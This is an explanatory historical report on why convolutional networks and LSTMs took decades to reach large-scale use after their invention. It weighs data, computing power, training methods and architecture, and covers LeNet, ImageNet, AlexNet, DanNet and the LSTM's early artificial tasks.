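# Why Convolutional Networks and LSTMs Waited Decades for Large-Scale Use

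## The two networks, the two gaps and the four explanations

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are two designs for artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn most of their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. CNNs work mainly on images, and LSTMs work on sequences such as speech or text. Both designs were already old when companies were using them on a huge scale in the mid-2010s. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) presented a CNN for reading handwritten digits. CNNs took over computer vision only after one of them, AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, a yearly competition at sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM in a journal in 1997, in *Long Short-Term Memory*. Google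 did not put a system built from LSTM layers, Google's Neural Machine Translation system (GNMT), into its main translation service until 2016.

The gap was 23 years for one design and 19 for the other. The usual explanations are that there was too little data, that computers were too slow, that nobody yet knew how to train such networks well, or that the designs were unfinished. Which explanation is right also affects how long we should expect a comparable new design to wait, since its inventor can now rent fast hardware and download enormous datasets. If slow hardware caused the old delays, they are little help in predicting the next one. If the delays came from years of tinkering with the design, a new design might need those years too.

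In this report, a network's architecture is its wiring, meaning which units connect to which and which of them share weights. A training method is anything that changes how people train the network without changing its wiring. The adoption lag is the number of years between an architecture's first working publication and its first large-scale use. Large-scale use means either training near the largest scale of the day or running in a mass-market service.

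### Units, weights and backpropagation

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the connection's weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation. In older networks the activation was usually an S-shaped curve such as tanh, which maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. For example, a unit with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.4, and no bias has a sum of 0.6 and outputs tanh(0.6), or about 0.54.

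Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the last layer gives the answer. A network that reads digits has ten output units, one per digit. The target output is +1 for the correct digit's unit and −1 for the other nine.

Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. If the unit above should have given 1 instead of 0.54, and the error is half the squared difference, then the slope of the error with respect to the first weight is about −0.33, so raising that weight lowers the error. Changing each weight by one tenth of its slope, in the direction that lowers the error, moves the first weight from 0.8 to 0.833 and the second from −0.4 to about −0.38. The output then rises to about 0.57. Repeating this over thousands of examples brings the weights to useful values.

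With several layers, the slope for an early weight is harder to calculate because that weight affects the error only through all the layers after it. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope contains a factor for each of those layers. Backpropagation calculates the slopes efficiently by starting at the output and working backwards, reusing each layer's result to compute the one before it. One backward sweep gives the slope for every weight. If most of the factors are smaller than one, their product shrinks towards zero and the early layers hardly learn. This is the vanishing gradient, and the mathematics of it comes later.

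People already had backpropagation in 1989. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, dates the algorithm to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and the proposal to train neural networks with it to Paul Werbos in 1982. Schmidhuber co-invented the LSTM and credits his own group with a good deal, which he concedes looks like a conflict of interest, but his dates are still useful.

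### Convolution and pooling

An ordinary network needs a large number of weights to process images. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image is connected to 2,304 units, the first layer alone has about 1.8 million weights, far too many to determine from a few thousand labelled digits. The network would overfit, meaning that it would fit the training examples and fail on new ones.

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, the follow-up to the 1989 digit reader, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues used 2,304 units in the first layer but only 104 weights, including biases. Each unit connects only to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The units form four grids of 24 by 24, and all 576 units in a grid share the same 25 weights and one bias. Each grid, called a feature map, acts as one small filter that slides across the image and records its response at every position. Mathematicians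 call this operation a convolution, hence the network's name. The reasoning is that a feature worth detecting in one corner of an image, such as the end of a pen stroke, is worth detecting everywhere else too.

For example, suppose a one-dimensional filter with weights −1 and +1 slides along the row of pixels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The responses are 0, 0, 1, 0, where the 1 marks the change from dark to light. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and the responses become 0, 0, 0, 1. The response moves with the edge, and because the same weights detect it in both positions, the network doesn't need to learn a second detector.

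Pooling then discards some of that positional detail. A pooling layer divides the feature map into small neighbourhoods and keeps one number for each, either the average, as in the 1989 follow-up, or the largest value, as in AlexNet. Pooling the responses above in pairs and keeping the larger value gives 0, 1 for both rows. This removes the small shift, which helps if the shift came from sloppy handwriting. A CNN stacks several rounds of convolution and pooling. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described the best-known early CNN, LeNet-5, which had about 60,000 weights.

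Weight sharing greatly reduces the data a network needs, but it reduces the arithmetic much less. LeNet-5 has 345,308 connections, nearly six for each weight, and each connection requires a multiplication and an addition every time the network processes an image. An arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A network's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

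The follow-up digit network had 2,578 weights but 98,442 connections, so classifying one image took about 200,000 FLOP. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per image, because the backward sweep and the computation of the slopes each take about as much as the forward pass. With 9,840 training images and 30 passes through them, the total was around 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP, ignoring the extra computation in Le Cun and colleagues' variant of backpropagation. Training took about three days on a Sun workstation, or about 0.7 million FLOP/s. AlexNet, 23 years after the first digit reader, trained for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs). Researchers waited days for training in both 1989 and 2012, but the 2012 machines did far more computation in that time.

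### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

The networks described so far take an input of fixed size and keep nothing from one input to the next. A recurrent network takes a sequence one item at a time, and at each step its units receive their own previous outputs along with the new item, so it can carry information forward. In "The keys that the porter left on the hall table are missing", the eleventh word is "are" rather than "is" because the second word, "keys", is plural. A recurrent network that predicts the next word has to keep a record in its units for nine steps that the subject is plural, while it reads three singular nouns.

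To train such a network, one unrolls it in time and treats each step as a layer, so a sequence of 100 steps behaves like a network 100 layers deep. The error signal then shrinks severely. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, about 0.003% is left after 100 steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, gave this as the reason conventional recurrent networks fail when the relevant items lie far apart in the sequence.

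The LSTM's answer is a memory cell, a unit connected to itself with a weight fixed at exactly 1. Anything in the cell stays there unchanged until something gets added to it, and an error signal travelling back through the cell neither shrinks nor grows. Around the cell stand gates. A gate is an ordinary unit with its own learned weights and an output between 0 and 1, by which the network multiplies whatever passes. In the original version the cell's content *s* at time *t* is

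*s*(*t*) = *s*(*t* − 1) + *i*(*t*) · *g*(*t*)

where *g* is the candidate input and *i* the value of the input gate. A second gate, the output gate, scales what the rest of the network receives from the cell.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's adding problem shows how the gates work. The network receives a long list of numbers, two of them marked, and at the end must output the sum of the marked two, rescaled. If the marked numbers in a list of 1,000 are 0.3 at step 4 and −0.1 at step 400, then in an ideal solution the input gate opens at step 4 and the cell takes in 0.3. The gate stays shut for the next 395 steps and opens again at step 400, which leaves 0.2 in the cell. The output gate opens only at the end. For lists of at least 1,000 items, the network needed 853,000 training sequences on average, after which it typically got one of 2,560 test sequences wrong.

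This early version had no way to empty the cell. If it was given two adding problems in a row without being reset by hand, the second sum started from the total of the first. Felix Gers and colleagues fixed this around 2000 with a third gate, the forget gate, which multiplies the old content *s*(*t* − 1) before the cell adds anything new. At a value near 1 the cell keeps what it holds, and near 0 it starts afresh. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2016) also covers the later changes. The inventors had originally passed the error signal back through time only inside the cells, but in 2005 Graves and Schmidhuber trained with the full gradient instead. Since then, "LSTM" has usually meant the version with the forget gate and the full gradient.

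### What each explanation predicts

One of the four explanations is a shortage of data. The digit network learned from 9,840 small images. AlexNet learned from about 1.2 million, each nearly 600 times larger, which gave it roughly 70,000 times as many raw input numbers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper by the University of Toronto team that built AlexNet, called the ImageNet collection the "essential missing ingredient". If data alone was missing, the 1989 design and training recipe, run on the computers of the time, should have done well on photographs as soon as someone labelled a million of them. Adoption should also have come early wherever labelled examples were plentiful.

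Handwriting recognition seems to support the data explanation, since banks were using LeNet-5 to read cheques by 1998, and LeCun and colleagues noted that large databases existed for problems with a big market. But images of digits are also small and need little computation, so the computing-power explanation would also account for this early success, and the example can't show which explanation is right.

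If only computing power was missing, the old design should work once someone scales it up with the same kinds of layers, activation and recipe. The date of the takeover should then follow the price of hardware, and a laboratory with a hundred times the usual budget should have succeeded years before the rest. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, leans toward this explanation for machine translation. His group had shown in the early 2000s that LSTMs could learn languages that older statistical models could not, and he writes that computing still had to become 1,000 times cheaper before Google and Facebook could build translators on them. In the same sentence he gives a different cause, that the result "took a while to sink in".

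Under the third explanation, a network with the 1989 wiring would train badly even with modern data and hardware, and would do fine once someone changed the training recipe. A better recipe should also help at the old scale, so a researcher who knew it in 1990 could have got part of the gain at the time. For AlexNet, the main candidate improvements to the recipe are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), dropout and data augmentation. ReLU is an activation that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, and data augmentation makes extra training images by cropping and mirroring existing ones.

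This explanation is hard to separate from the first two. On a small four-layer CNN, the AlexNet team found that ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than tanh units, so changing the activation function sped up training as much as a computer six times faster would have. Augmentation similarly substitutes for more data. Dropout reduced overfitting but roughly doubled the number of training steps, so it uses extra computation to make up for limited data. Methods can also be "missing" even when they are known. Schmidhuber's history dates the first ReLUs to 1969 and a forerunner of dropout to 1990. If he is right, these methods were available but few people had a reason to use them.

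The last explanation is that the architecture was unfinished, and no amount of data or hardware and no change of recipe would have made the original wiring work. If so, adoption should follow fairly soon after someone adds the missing piece. For the LSTM, the obvious candidate is the forget gate. For CNNs it might be depth, because when the AlexNet team removed any one of the middle layers, the share of images for which the network's first guess was wrong rose by about 2 percentage points. But depth could be credited to either computing power or architecture, since adding more layers of the same kind looks like scaling up but also changes which units connect to which.

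All four explanations depend on the task. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues listed three things that had changed their field over the previous decade: cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases and powerful learning techniques. These cover three of the four explanations, and LeCun and colleagues were right about cheques, but photographs took another 14 years. "Enough data" or "enough computing power" therefore means enough for a particular task.

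The lag also can't be divided into percentages, with so much due to data and so much to hardware. Suppose, with invented dates, that a network needs a dataset that appears in 2009, hardware that becomes affordable in 2010 and a training trick from 2011. If researchers in 1990 had only the dataset or only the hardware, the takeover would still happen in 2011. If they had only the trick, it would happen one year sooner, and if they had all three, two decades sooner. An ingredient can be indispensable and still explain almost none of the delay by itself if the others arrived at about the same time.

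Researchers' opinions could also lengthen a lag, even when everything needed was available. The AlexNet team recalls that many researchers had wrongly concluded that training a deep network from random starting weights was too hard. Researchers who believed this had little reason to collect the data or buy the hardware.

### Which years to count

The figures of 23 and 19 years depend on which start and end dates are chosen. CNNs have at least three defensible start dates. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, usually dated to 1980 (Schmidhuber says 1979), already had alternating layers of filters and downsampling, but Fukushima did not train it with backpropagation. The digit network of 1989 did use backpropagation, and LeNet-5 followed in 1998. The end date also varies. Schmidhuber counts 2011 as the first year in which a pure deep CNN won computer vision contests. *Deep Learning in Neural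 Networks* (2014) describes an earlier candidate, a larger system with a CNN component that won three video-analysis competitions in 2009. By 2017, when the AlexNet paper appeared in a new edition, its team could list Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu among the companies using deep networks for vision. The table gives the lag in years for each pairing.

| CNN, counting from | Commercial cheque reading (by 1998) | First contest win by a pure deep CNN (2011) | AlexNet, one of the largest CNNs to that date (2012) | Use by large internet companies (by 2017) |
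|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neocognitron, 1980 | at most 18 | 31 | 32 | at most 37 |
| Digit network, 1989 | at most 9 | 22 | 23 | at most 28 |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | 0 | 13 | 14 | at most 19 |

The LSTM's starting points are a 1995 technical report, the 1997 journal paper, the forget gate and the full-gradient version. LSTMs won three handwriting contests in 2009. According to Schmidhuber, Google's speech recognition on Android phones began using them in 2015, the earliest product use for which he gives a year.

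| LSTM, counting from | First contest wins (2009) | Speech recognition on Android (2015) | Google's translation service (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report, 1995 | 14 | 20 | 21 |
| Journal paper, 1997 | 12 | 18 | 19 |
| Forget gate, about 2000 | 9 | 15 | 16 |
| Full-gradient version, 2005 | 4 | 10 | 11 |

The CNN's lag can thus be anywhere from zero to more than thirty years, and the LSTM's from 4 to 21. The headline figures are not directly comparable, because the CNN's 23 years end with a very large training run and the LSTM's 19 with a mass-market service. When both are measured to the same milestone, which network was faster depends on the milestone used. The CNN took 22 years from 1989 to win its first contest, and the LSTM took only 12 from 1997. But the CNN took at most 9 years to reach its first use in a product, while the LSTM took 18.

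The choice of a start date also favors some of the four explanations over others. Counting the LSTM's wait from the forget gate attributes the first three of the 19 years to an unfinished architecture. Counting from 2005 attributes the first eight to architecture and training method together, before considering any evidence about data or hardware. Those two explanations account for at most eight years, and perhaps fewer, because computers were also too slow for large-scale translation during that period, and a finished LSTM in 1997 might have had to wait just as long.

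## Convolutional networks from 1989 to 2012: uses, contests and rejections

### Zip codes and cheques

In 1989, LeCun and colleagues trained a CNN to read handwritten zip code digits. The US Postal Service and its contractors supplied 9,298 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The team trained the network, which had 9,760 weights, on 7,291 of these and kept the other 2,007 for testing. Training took 23 passes through the training set and three days on a Sun workstation, and the network got about 5% of the test digits wrong.

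Le Cun and colleagues removed the least useful weights from the follow-up network, roughly three quarters of them, and the smaller network recognized handwriting about as well. It misclassified 3.4% of its test set, but it made no mistakes on the 700 printed digits in that set, so its error rate on handwriting was about 4.6%. Around half of the mistakes were on digits that the contractors had cut out badly, and another quarter were on mislabeled digits. Only the remaining quarter could be attributed to the network, and people found some of those digits ambiguous too.

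Such a network can be useful long before it is perfect, because it can decline to answer when it is unsure. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, describes a cheque reader built around a version of LeNet-5. A bank began using it in June 1996. On a realistic mixture of business and personal cheques, it read 50% correctly, rejected 49% and got 1% wrong. Clerks who had typed in every amount could now skip half of them, and Le Cun and colleagues judged the system economically viable. NCR built it into its line of back-office cheque-reading machines. Counting from 1989, the CNN took seven years to reach a commercial product.

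The number of cheques the system read is less certain. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues gave two figures in the same paper, "several million" a day in the abstract and "millions" a month in the introduction, which could differ by a factor of twenty or more. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, put the share at between 10% and 20% of all US cheques by the late 1990s. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes a similar figure from the journalist Cade Metz, more than 10% at one point. The 1998 counts and the 2019 share come from the people who built the system. But even by the lowest figure, the design was in heavy daily use while most researchers were losing interest in it.

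The cheque reader also counts against the idea that nobody had enough labelled images before ImageNet. Le Cun and colleagues first trained its network on 500,000 images of single handwritten and printed characters, more than 40% as many images as AlexNet learned from 16 years later. The two collections are not equivalent, because the character images were only 32 by 32 pixels and a character is much simpler than a dog or a ship. Still, AT&T could get half a million labelled images in the mid-1990s when a product justified the expense.

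LeCun and colleagues also had evidence in 1998 that more data and bigger networks would help. They trained networks of different sizes on the 60,000 training images in MNIST, their benchmark of handwritten digits. A network with about 2,600 weights got 1.7% of the test digits wrong, one with 17,000 weights got 1.1% wrong, and LeNet-5, with 60,000 weights, got 0.95% wrong. They had tuned the size of the smallest network to the older zip code data, and it was too small to make good use of MNIST. They also trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, and concluded that still more would improve it. When they added 540,000 artificially distorted copies, LeNet-5's error fell to 0.8%.

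One reason researchers didn't all switch to CNNs in 1998 is that other methods were nearly as good at recognizing digits. The best result that LeCun and colleagues reported on MNIST for a support vector machine (SVM), a method that looks for the boundary leaving the widest possible gap between two classes, was also a 0.8% error rate. The CNN took far less computation to run, since an ordinary SVM needed about 14 million multiplications and additions per digit, some forty times as many as LeNet-5. That mattered to a bank, but a researcher who wanted the lowest error had no strong reason to choose the CNN. The advantage of learned filters would show up on harder images, but according to Understanding AI, attempts to apply neural networks to larger and more complex images in those years went badly.

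### The lean years

Machine-learning researchers' interest in neural networks faded in the mid-1990s and stayed low for more than a decade. LeCun blames slow computers, the small number of tasks that justified the expense of collecting large labelled datasets, the effort of writing flexible software, and research institutions' reluctance to give their software away. He writes that a typical Unix workstation managed about 10 million FLOP/s and that training a simple character recogniser on one could take weeks.

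The two software reasons don't fit neatly into any of the four explanations from the previous section. LeCun and Léon Bottou began writing their own neural-network simulator in 1987, before languages such as Python made numerical work easy. AT&T did not release it until 2002, when LeCun and Bottou were leaving the company, and by then few people cared about neural networks. Anyone outside Bell Labs who wanted to try a CNN in 1995 had to write all the code themselves, working from a paper. A skilled person could do that in months, so the lack of software doesn't explain a delay of two decades, but it probably discouraged many researchers who might otherwise have tried.

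In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt got a CNN's error on the MNIST handwritten digits down to 0.40%. They used elastic distortions, which make extra training images by warping each digit as if it were drawn on a rubber sheet and stretched. No CNN beat the 0.40% error for the next eight years.

Researchers working on object recognition had far less data. Caltech 101, a standard dataset that Fei-Fei Li built during her doctorate, had 9,000 images in 101 categories. NORB's training set had only five different objects per class. CIFAR-10 had 50,000 training images, but each was only 32 by 32 pixels. Many vision researchers regarded MNIST and CIFAR as toy problems, and good results on them did little to persuade these researchers.

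Around 2003 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, started a programme of workshops and summer schools explicitly to make neural networks respectable again. The programme had begun to work by 2007, and the main attraction was a training method called unsupervised pre-training. Researchers trained the network one layer at a time on unlabelled data, then trained the whole network on labelled examples in the ordinary way. John Platt of Microsoft Research explained in *Deep Learning Comes of Age*, published in Communications of the ACM the year after AlexNet's win, that networks that started from purely random weights "would get lost".

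Pre-training turned out to be unnecessary for vision. AlexNet started from random weights and did not use it, although its builders expected that pre-training would help. According to Schmidhuber (2021), his group had already shown by 2011 that deep networks could do without it. The late 2000s therefore fit awkwardly with the explanation that deep networks were waiting for a better training method. Many of the people who still believed in deep networks thought that such a method was missing, but they were most excited about pre-training, and a different method turned out to matter.

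CNNs had some successes on real photographs before 2012. LeCun mentions record results in detecting pedestrians and labelling the regions of a scene, and says that the computer vision community largely ignored them. He may be somewhat bitter because the work was close to his own, but the AlexNet team gives a similar account.

### Graphics processors before AlexNet

Neural networks, including CNNs, were trained on GPUs before AlexNet. In 2004 Oh and Jung ran an ordinary neural network on a graphics card, which according to Schmidhuber made it 20 times faster. In 2006 Chellapilla, Puri and Simard ran a shallow CNN for document processing on a GPU, but made it only four times faster. Machine Learning FAQ's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* lists two more attempts, by Uetz and Behnke in 2009 and by Strigl and colleagues in 2010. Programmers of these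 early versions had to tailor the network to the quirks of the card or rely on general-purpose libraries, which made it difficult to try different designs.

The GPU code that made a real difference came from Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland in 2011. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues described a program that could train large CNNs of many shapes "within days instead of months". Schmidhuber says the speed-up was 60-fold. Part of the gain came from newer hardware, since moving from one Nvidia card to its successor made the program two to three times faster.

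Their method was surprisingly old-fashioned. They used the same scaled tanh activation as LeCun and colleagues in 1998, set the starting weights to random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05, and trained with plain backpropagation, updating the weights after every image. They did not use ReLU or dropout. The biggest difference in wiring from the 1998 design was the use of max pooling, which Schmidhuber traces to 1990, instead of average pooling.

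This method set records on three benchmarks. The error was 0.35% on MNIST, against 0.40% for the best earlier CNN, and 2.53% on NORB, against 2.87%. Deeper networks did better. On MNIST, a network with two convolutional layers had an error of 0.55%, and one with six had 0.35%. These results show that deep CNNs could be trained with tanh units and random starting weights.

The margin was thinner on CIFAR-10, the only one of the three made up of natural colour photographs. The error was 19.51%, against a previous best of 20.40% by a different method. Two results suggest that a shortage of training data was limiting the group. When Cireşan and colleagues trained without shifted copies of the images, the error didn't fall below 28%, and adding the copies brought it to about 20%. By then they also had the computing power to widen the network from 100 feature maps per layer to 200, 300 and 400,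 but the error stopped improving at 300.

Between May 2011 and September 2012 the group's networks, now often called DanNet after Dan Cireşan, won four contests in a row. The first was on Chinese handwriting. The second was on traffic signs, where the network got 0.56% wrong, compared with an average of 1.16% for the human test subjects and 1.69% for a system from LeCun's team. The other two were on segmenting images and on finding signs of cancer in large medical images. Schmidhuber counts these wins as the start of the "deep CNN revolution" and says that industry took a great interest. Industry may well have been interested, but most of the vision community switched to convolutional networks only after the ImageNet contest, so the earlier wins had not been enough to convince them.

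### How ImageNet came about

Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet in 2007, as a new professor at Princeton. According to Understanding AI, which draws on her memoir, she went from 9,000 images to 14 million. Li had noticed that algorithms did better when she trained them on larger and more varied collections. She had also come across an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that a person recognises roughly 30,000 kinds of objects. She took the categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 English words, keeping only the nouns for countable things, about 22,000 in all.

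Li planned to find candidate pictures with Google's image search and then have people check that each one showed what it was supposed to. She had done the checking for Caltech 101 herself, over a few months. For ImageNet she planned to hire dozens of undergraduates, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that the job would take more than 18 years. Then she heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website a couple of years old where anyone could pay a large pool of strangers to do small tasks. The work took two years on Mechanical Turk, with three people looking at every image.

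Few of Li's colleagues were impressed by ImageNet. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". When her team presented it at the main computer vision conference in 2009, the organisers gave it a poster instead of a talk. Li then turned part of the collection into the ImageNet contest, and eleven teams entered in 2010. An SVM won, with what Li called a slight improvement on existing work. Fewer teams entered in 2011, and another SVM won, barely beating the previous one. Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right.

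The first two contests show that a large dataset was useful only to people with a method that could exploit it. The contest dataset was public and more than a hundred times larger than Caltech 101, but for two years the methods that vision researchers preferred gained very little from it.

### AlexNet and the 2012 contest

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Hinton, at the University of Toronto, had such a method. Hinton's group had used GPUs since at least 2009, when it trained a speech recogniser on Nvidia's CUDA platform, which lets people program graphics cards for purposes other than graphics. Hinton was so pleased with the result that he told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, and then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused.

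AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. It has 650,000 units and 60 million weights, a thousand times as many weights as LeNet-5. Nearly all the weights are in the fully connected layers, since no convolutional layer has more than 1% of them. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on a GTX 580, so Krizhevsky split it over two of these cards, and the halves exchanged results only at certain layers. Cireşan and colleagues had also used gaming cards of this kind. Training went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times.

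LeNet-5 had one weight for every training image, while AlexNet had 50 and overfitted badly even with ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. The team reduced the overfitting in part by cropping random patches of 224 by 224 pixels from images of 256 by 256 and mirroring half of them, which gave 2,048 versions of every photograph. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that without these copies they would have had to use much smaller networks. Dropout also reduced overfitting. With both methods, the photographs were only just enough to train a network of this size.

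Each system had five guesses per image, and the top-5 error is the share of images for which all five were wrong. AlexNet's contest entry got 15.3% and the runner-up 26.2%. Both scores came from combining several models, though people usually quote them as if each came from one. The runner-up averaged several classifiers that used hand-designed descriptions of image patches. The winning entry averaged seven CNNs, two of which were first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images. One AlexNet alone got 18.2%, and an average of five got 16.4%. A single network trained only on the contest data therefore still led the runner-up by 8 percentage points, a large margin for a contest whose best result had barely improved the year before.

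The extra data reduced the error surprisingly little. A network trained first on the 15 million images and then on the contest set had an error of 16.6%, 1.6 points lower than the single AlexNet. It had learned from about twelve times as many photographs, and it also had an additional convolutional layer, which may account for some of the gain. Data was clearly important in going from tens of thousands of images to a million, but beyond that, more images brought smaller gains for a network that could just fit on two gaming cards.

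Krizhevsky presented the result to a packed room in Florence in October 2012. LeCun stood up in the audience and called it an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision. Andrew Zisserman, a leading vision researcher at Oxford, told Communications of the ACM that it was "a staggeringly impressive improvement". Some people doubted that the approach would work on other tasks, such as finding several objects in one picture, or that other groups could reproduce it. Other groups did reproduce it, and most of the field switched within about two years. Within months, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his students had set up.

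Shortly before that rapid switch, around the time of AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators. According to the AlexNet team, it was rejected on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They write that most vision researchers then thought such a system had to be designed by hand, with a detailed understanding of the task, and that showing a network labelled pictures would never be enough.

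The people who tell this story have a reason to tell it, the reviewers' side is missing, and papers get rejected for all kinds of reasons. The ban can't have been total, because the same conference apparently accepted a paper on DanNet in July 2012. But Li, who was sympathetic to learning from data, remembers that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as a "dusty artifact". A young researcher who recognized this attitude in 2010 would have worked on something else. That must have slowed progress, though it is hard to say by how much, and the resistance collapsed almost at once when someone won by a large enough margin on a test that the field respected.

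### What the participants think was missing

In a new edition of their paper, the AlexNet team wrote that deep networks had disappointed people in the 1980s because the networks needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation. They emphasized the data more, calling ImageNet the missing ingredient.

The dates only partly support the view that CNNs were waiting for a large dataset. ImageNet was public from 2009 and its contest ran from 2010, but no CNN won until 2012. If the dataset had been the last thing missing, somebody with a CNN should have done well in the first contest. Fast, flexible GPU code for deep CNNs was not yet available in 2010. Cireşan and colleagues had theirs in February 2011, on the newest generation of cards, and Krizhevsky had his the following year, so the win came sooner after the GPU code than after the dataset.

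The team did not always credit only data and compute. In the original 2012 part of the paper, they ranked ReLU as the most important of the network's novel features and wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using traditional activations. Soon after the contest, Hinton told Communications of the ACM that the failures of the 1980s had three causes: slow computers, too little labelled data, and no good way to set the initial weights. The new edition omits the third cause. I don't think one should read much into this, since people simplify stories when they retell them, but the explanation that names only data and compute came later.

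Schmidhuber argues instead that ReLU and dropout helped but nobody needed them to win vision contests, and that the only really important task at the time was using GPUs to speed up known ways of training CNNs. His own group's record is good evidence for part of this, since DanNet won four contests with tanh units and plain backpropagation, and its main novelty was speed.

His argument is weaker because those contests were smaller than ImageNet. Nobody showed at the time that DanNet's method would have won on ImageNet, and a network with 50 weights per training image depends much more on techniques against overfitting than one that reads traffic signs. The CIFAR-10 experiments also weaken his argument, because his colleagues had more than enough GPUs and a larger network stopped helping. Faster training was enough for handwriting and traffic signs, but recognizing all kinds of objects in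 photographs probably also required ImageNet's million images.

The DanNet and AlexNet groups used the same model of graphics card less than two years apart, so hardware can't explain why AlexNet's victories persuaded most vision researchers when DanNet's had not. AlexNet had a bigger dataset, a much larger winning margin, a contest that the field had been watching, and code that anyone could download.

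LeCun gives that last point more weight than the others do. He attributes the revival to improved methods, larger datasets, cheap GPUs capable of around a trillion FLOP/s, and open-source software. He says the first three produced the records, and the software let other people repeat them because it contained all the engineering tricks that a paper leaves out. He notes that Krizhevsky was not the first to train a CNN on a GPU, and that good results are "essential but not sufficient" for a method to spread.

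Free software is a good explanation for the two-year switch to convolutional networks after AlexNet. Cireşan and colleagues described writing GPU code by hand as very time-consuming and prone to error, and Schmidhuber says that DanNet's success required a precise understanding of how GPUs worked internally. Most vision researchers lacked that knowledge, but after AlexNet they could run somebody else's program, and they did. The lack of free software explains the preceding twenty years less well, since one determined person could write the tools once there was a reason to.

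LeCun's account fits the record best of the three, although a list of four factors will always fit better than a list of one. Li's account is similar. She has said that neural networks, big data and GPU computing came together for the first time in AlexNet, which would mean that there was no single missing ingredient.

### Why nobody built a million-image dataset earlier

Researchers could in principle have collected labelled photographs in the 1990s, but one obstacle was finding the pictures. Li used Google's image search to find candidates, whereas a researcher in 1992 would have had to scan photographs one at a time.

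Labour is the obstacle that people mention most, because of the 18-year estimate for labelling the full ImageNet. AlexNet's training set was about a twelfth of that size. If the estimate was for about the final 14 million images, the same team of students could have labelled AlexNet's 1.2 million in around a year and a half. This is a rough calculation, and Li's actual target at the time may have been different, but it suggests that a well-funded laboratory or company could have afforded a contest-sized dataset without Mechanical Turk as soon as the web could supply the pictures. The half a million characters used to train the cheque reader also support this.

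Hardly anyone wanted a large labelled image dataset before ImageNet, which largely explains why none was built earlier. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li said in an interview, and the contests of 2010 and 2011 showed that they had some reason not to, given the methods of the day. The few people working on CNNs might have wanted a million photographs, but they could not have used them in 1998, when LeCun's workstations needed weeks to train a small network that read characters. The shortage of data was therefore partly a result of the shortage of computing power, since there was little point in paying for labels that no available machine could learn from.

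By about 2005 this excuse had become less convincing, and the collection could probably have come a few years sooner than it did. It had nothing to do with CNNs. Li was hardly thinking about neural networks when she started, and she carried on against the advice of people she respected. Another project, LabelMe, had collected hundreds of thousands of annotated images by 2008, so a large dataset of some kind was likely to appear around then. But the timing still depended on Li's stubbornness and on a labour market that Amazon had opened for other reasons.

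## LSTM from 1997 to 2016: from artificial tasks to Google Translate

### What the 1997 network could do

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote programs to generate the LSTM's first training data, whereas building ImageNet took two years and many paid workers. They tested the 1997 design on six groups of artificial tasks, nearly all of which required the network to remember information from early in a sequence until much later.

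One task had only two possible sequences. Both had the same middle, but one began and ended with x and the other with y, so the network could predict the last symbol only by remembering the first. With a delay of four steps, an ordinary recurrent network learned the task in 78% of trials at best. With a delay of ten steps, it never learned the task, even after five million sequences. The LSTM learned it in every trial with a delay of 100 steps, after about 5,000 sequences. In a harder version, random symbols filled the middle and the delay was at least 1,000 steps. The LSTM learned that version from 49,000 sequences.

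Hochreiter and Schmidhuber needed new tasks because the old ones were too easy. *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* showed that several problems in the literature on long delays could be solved by setting a network's weights at random, over and over, until it worked. This was faster than the methods that the problems were supposed to promote, and on one of them it beat the LSTM too.

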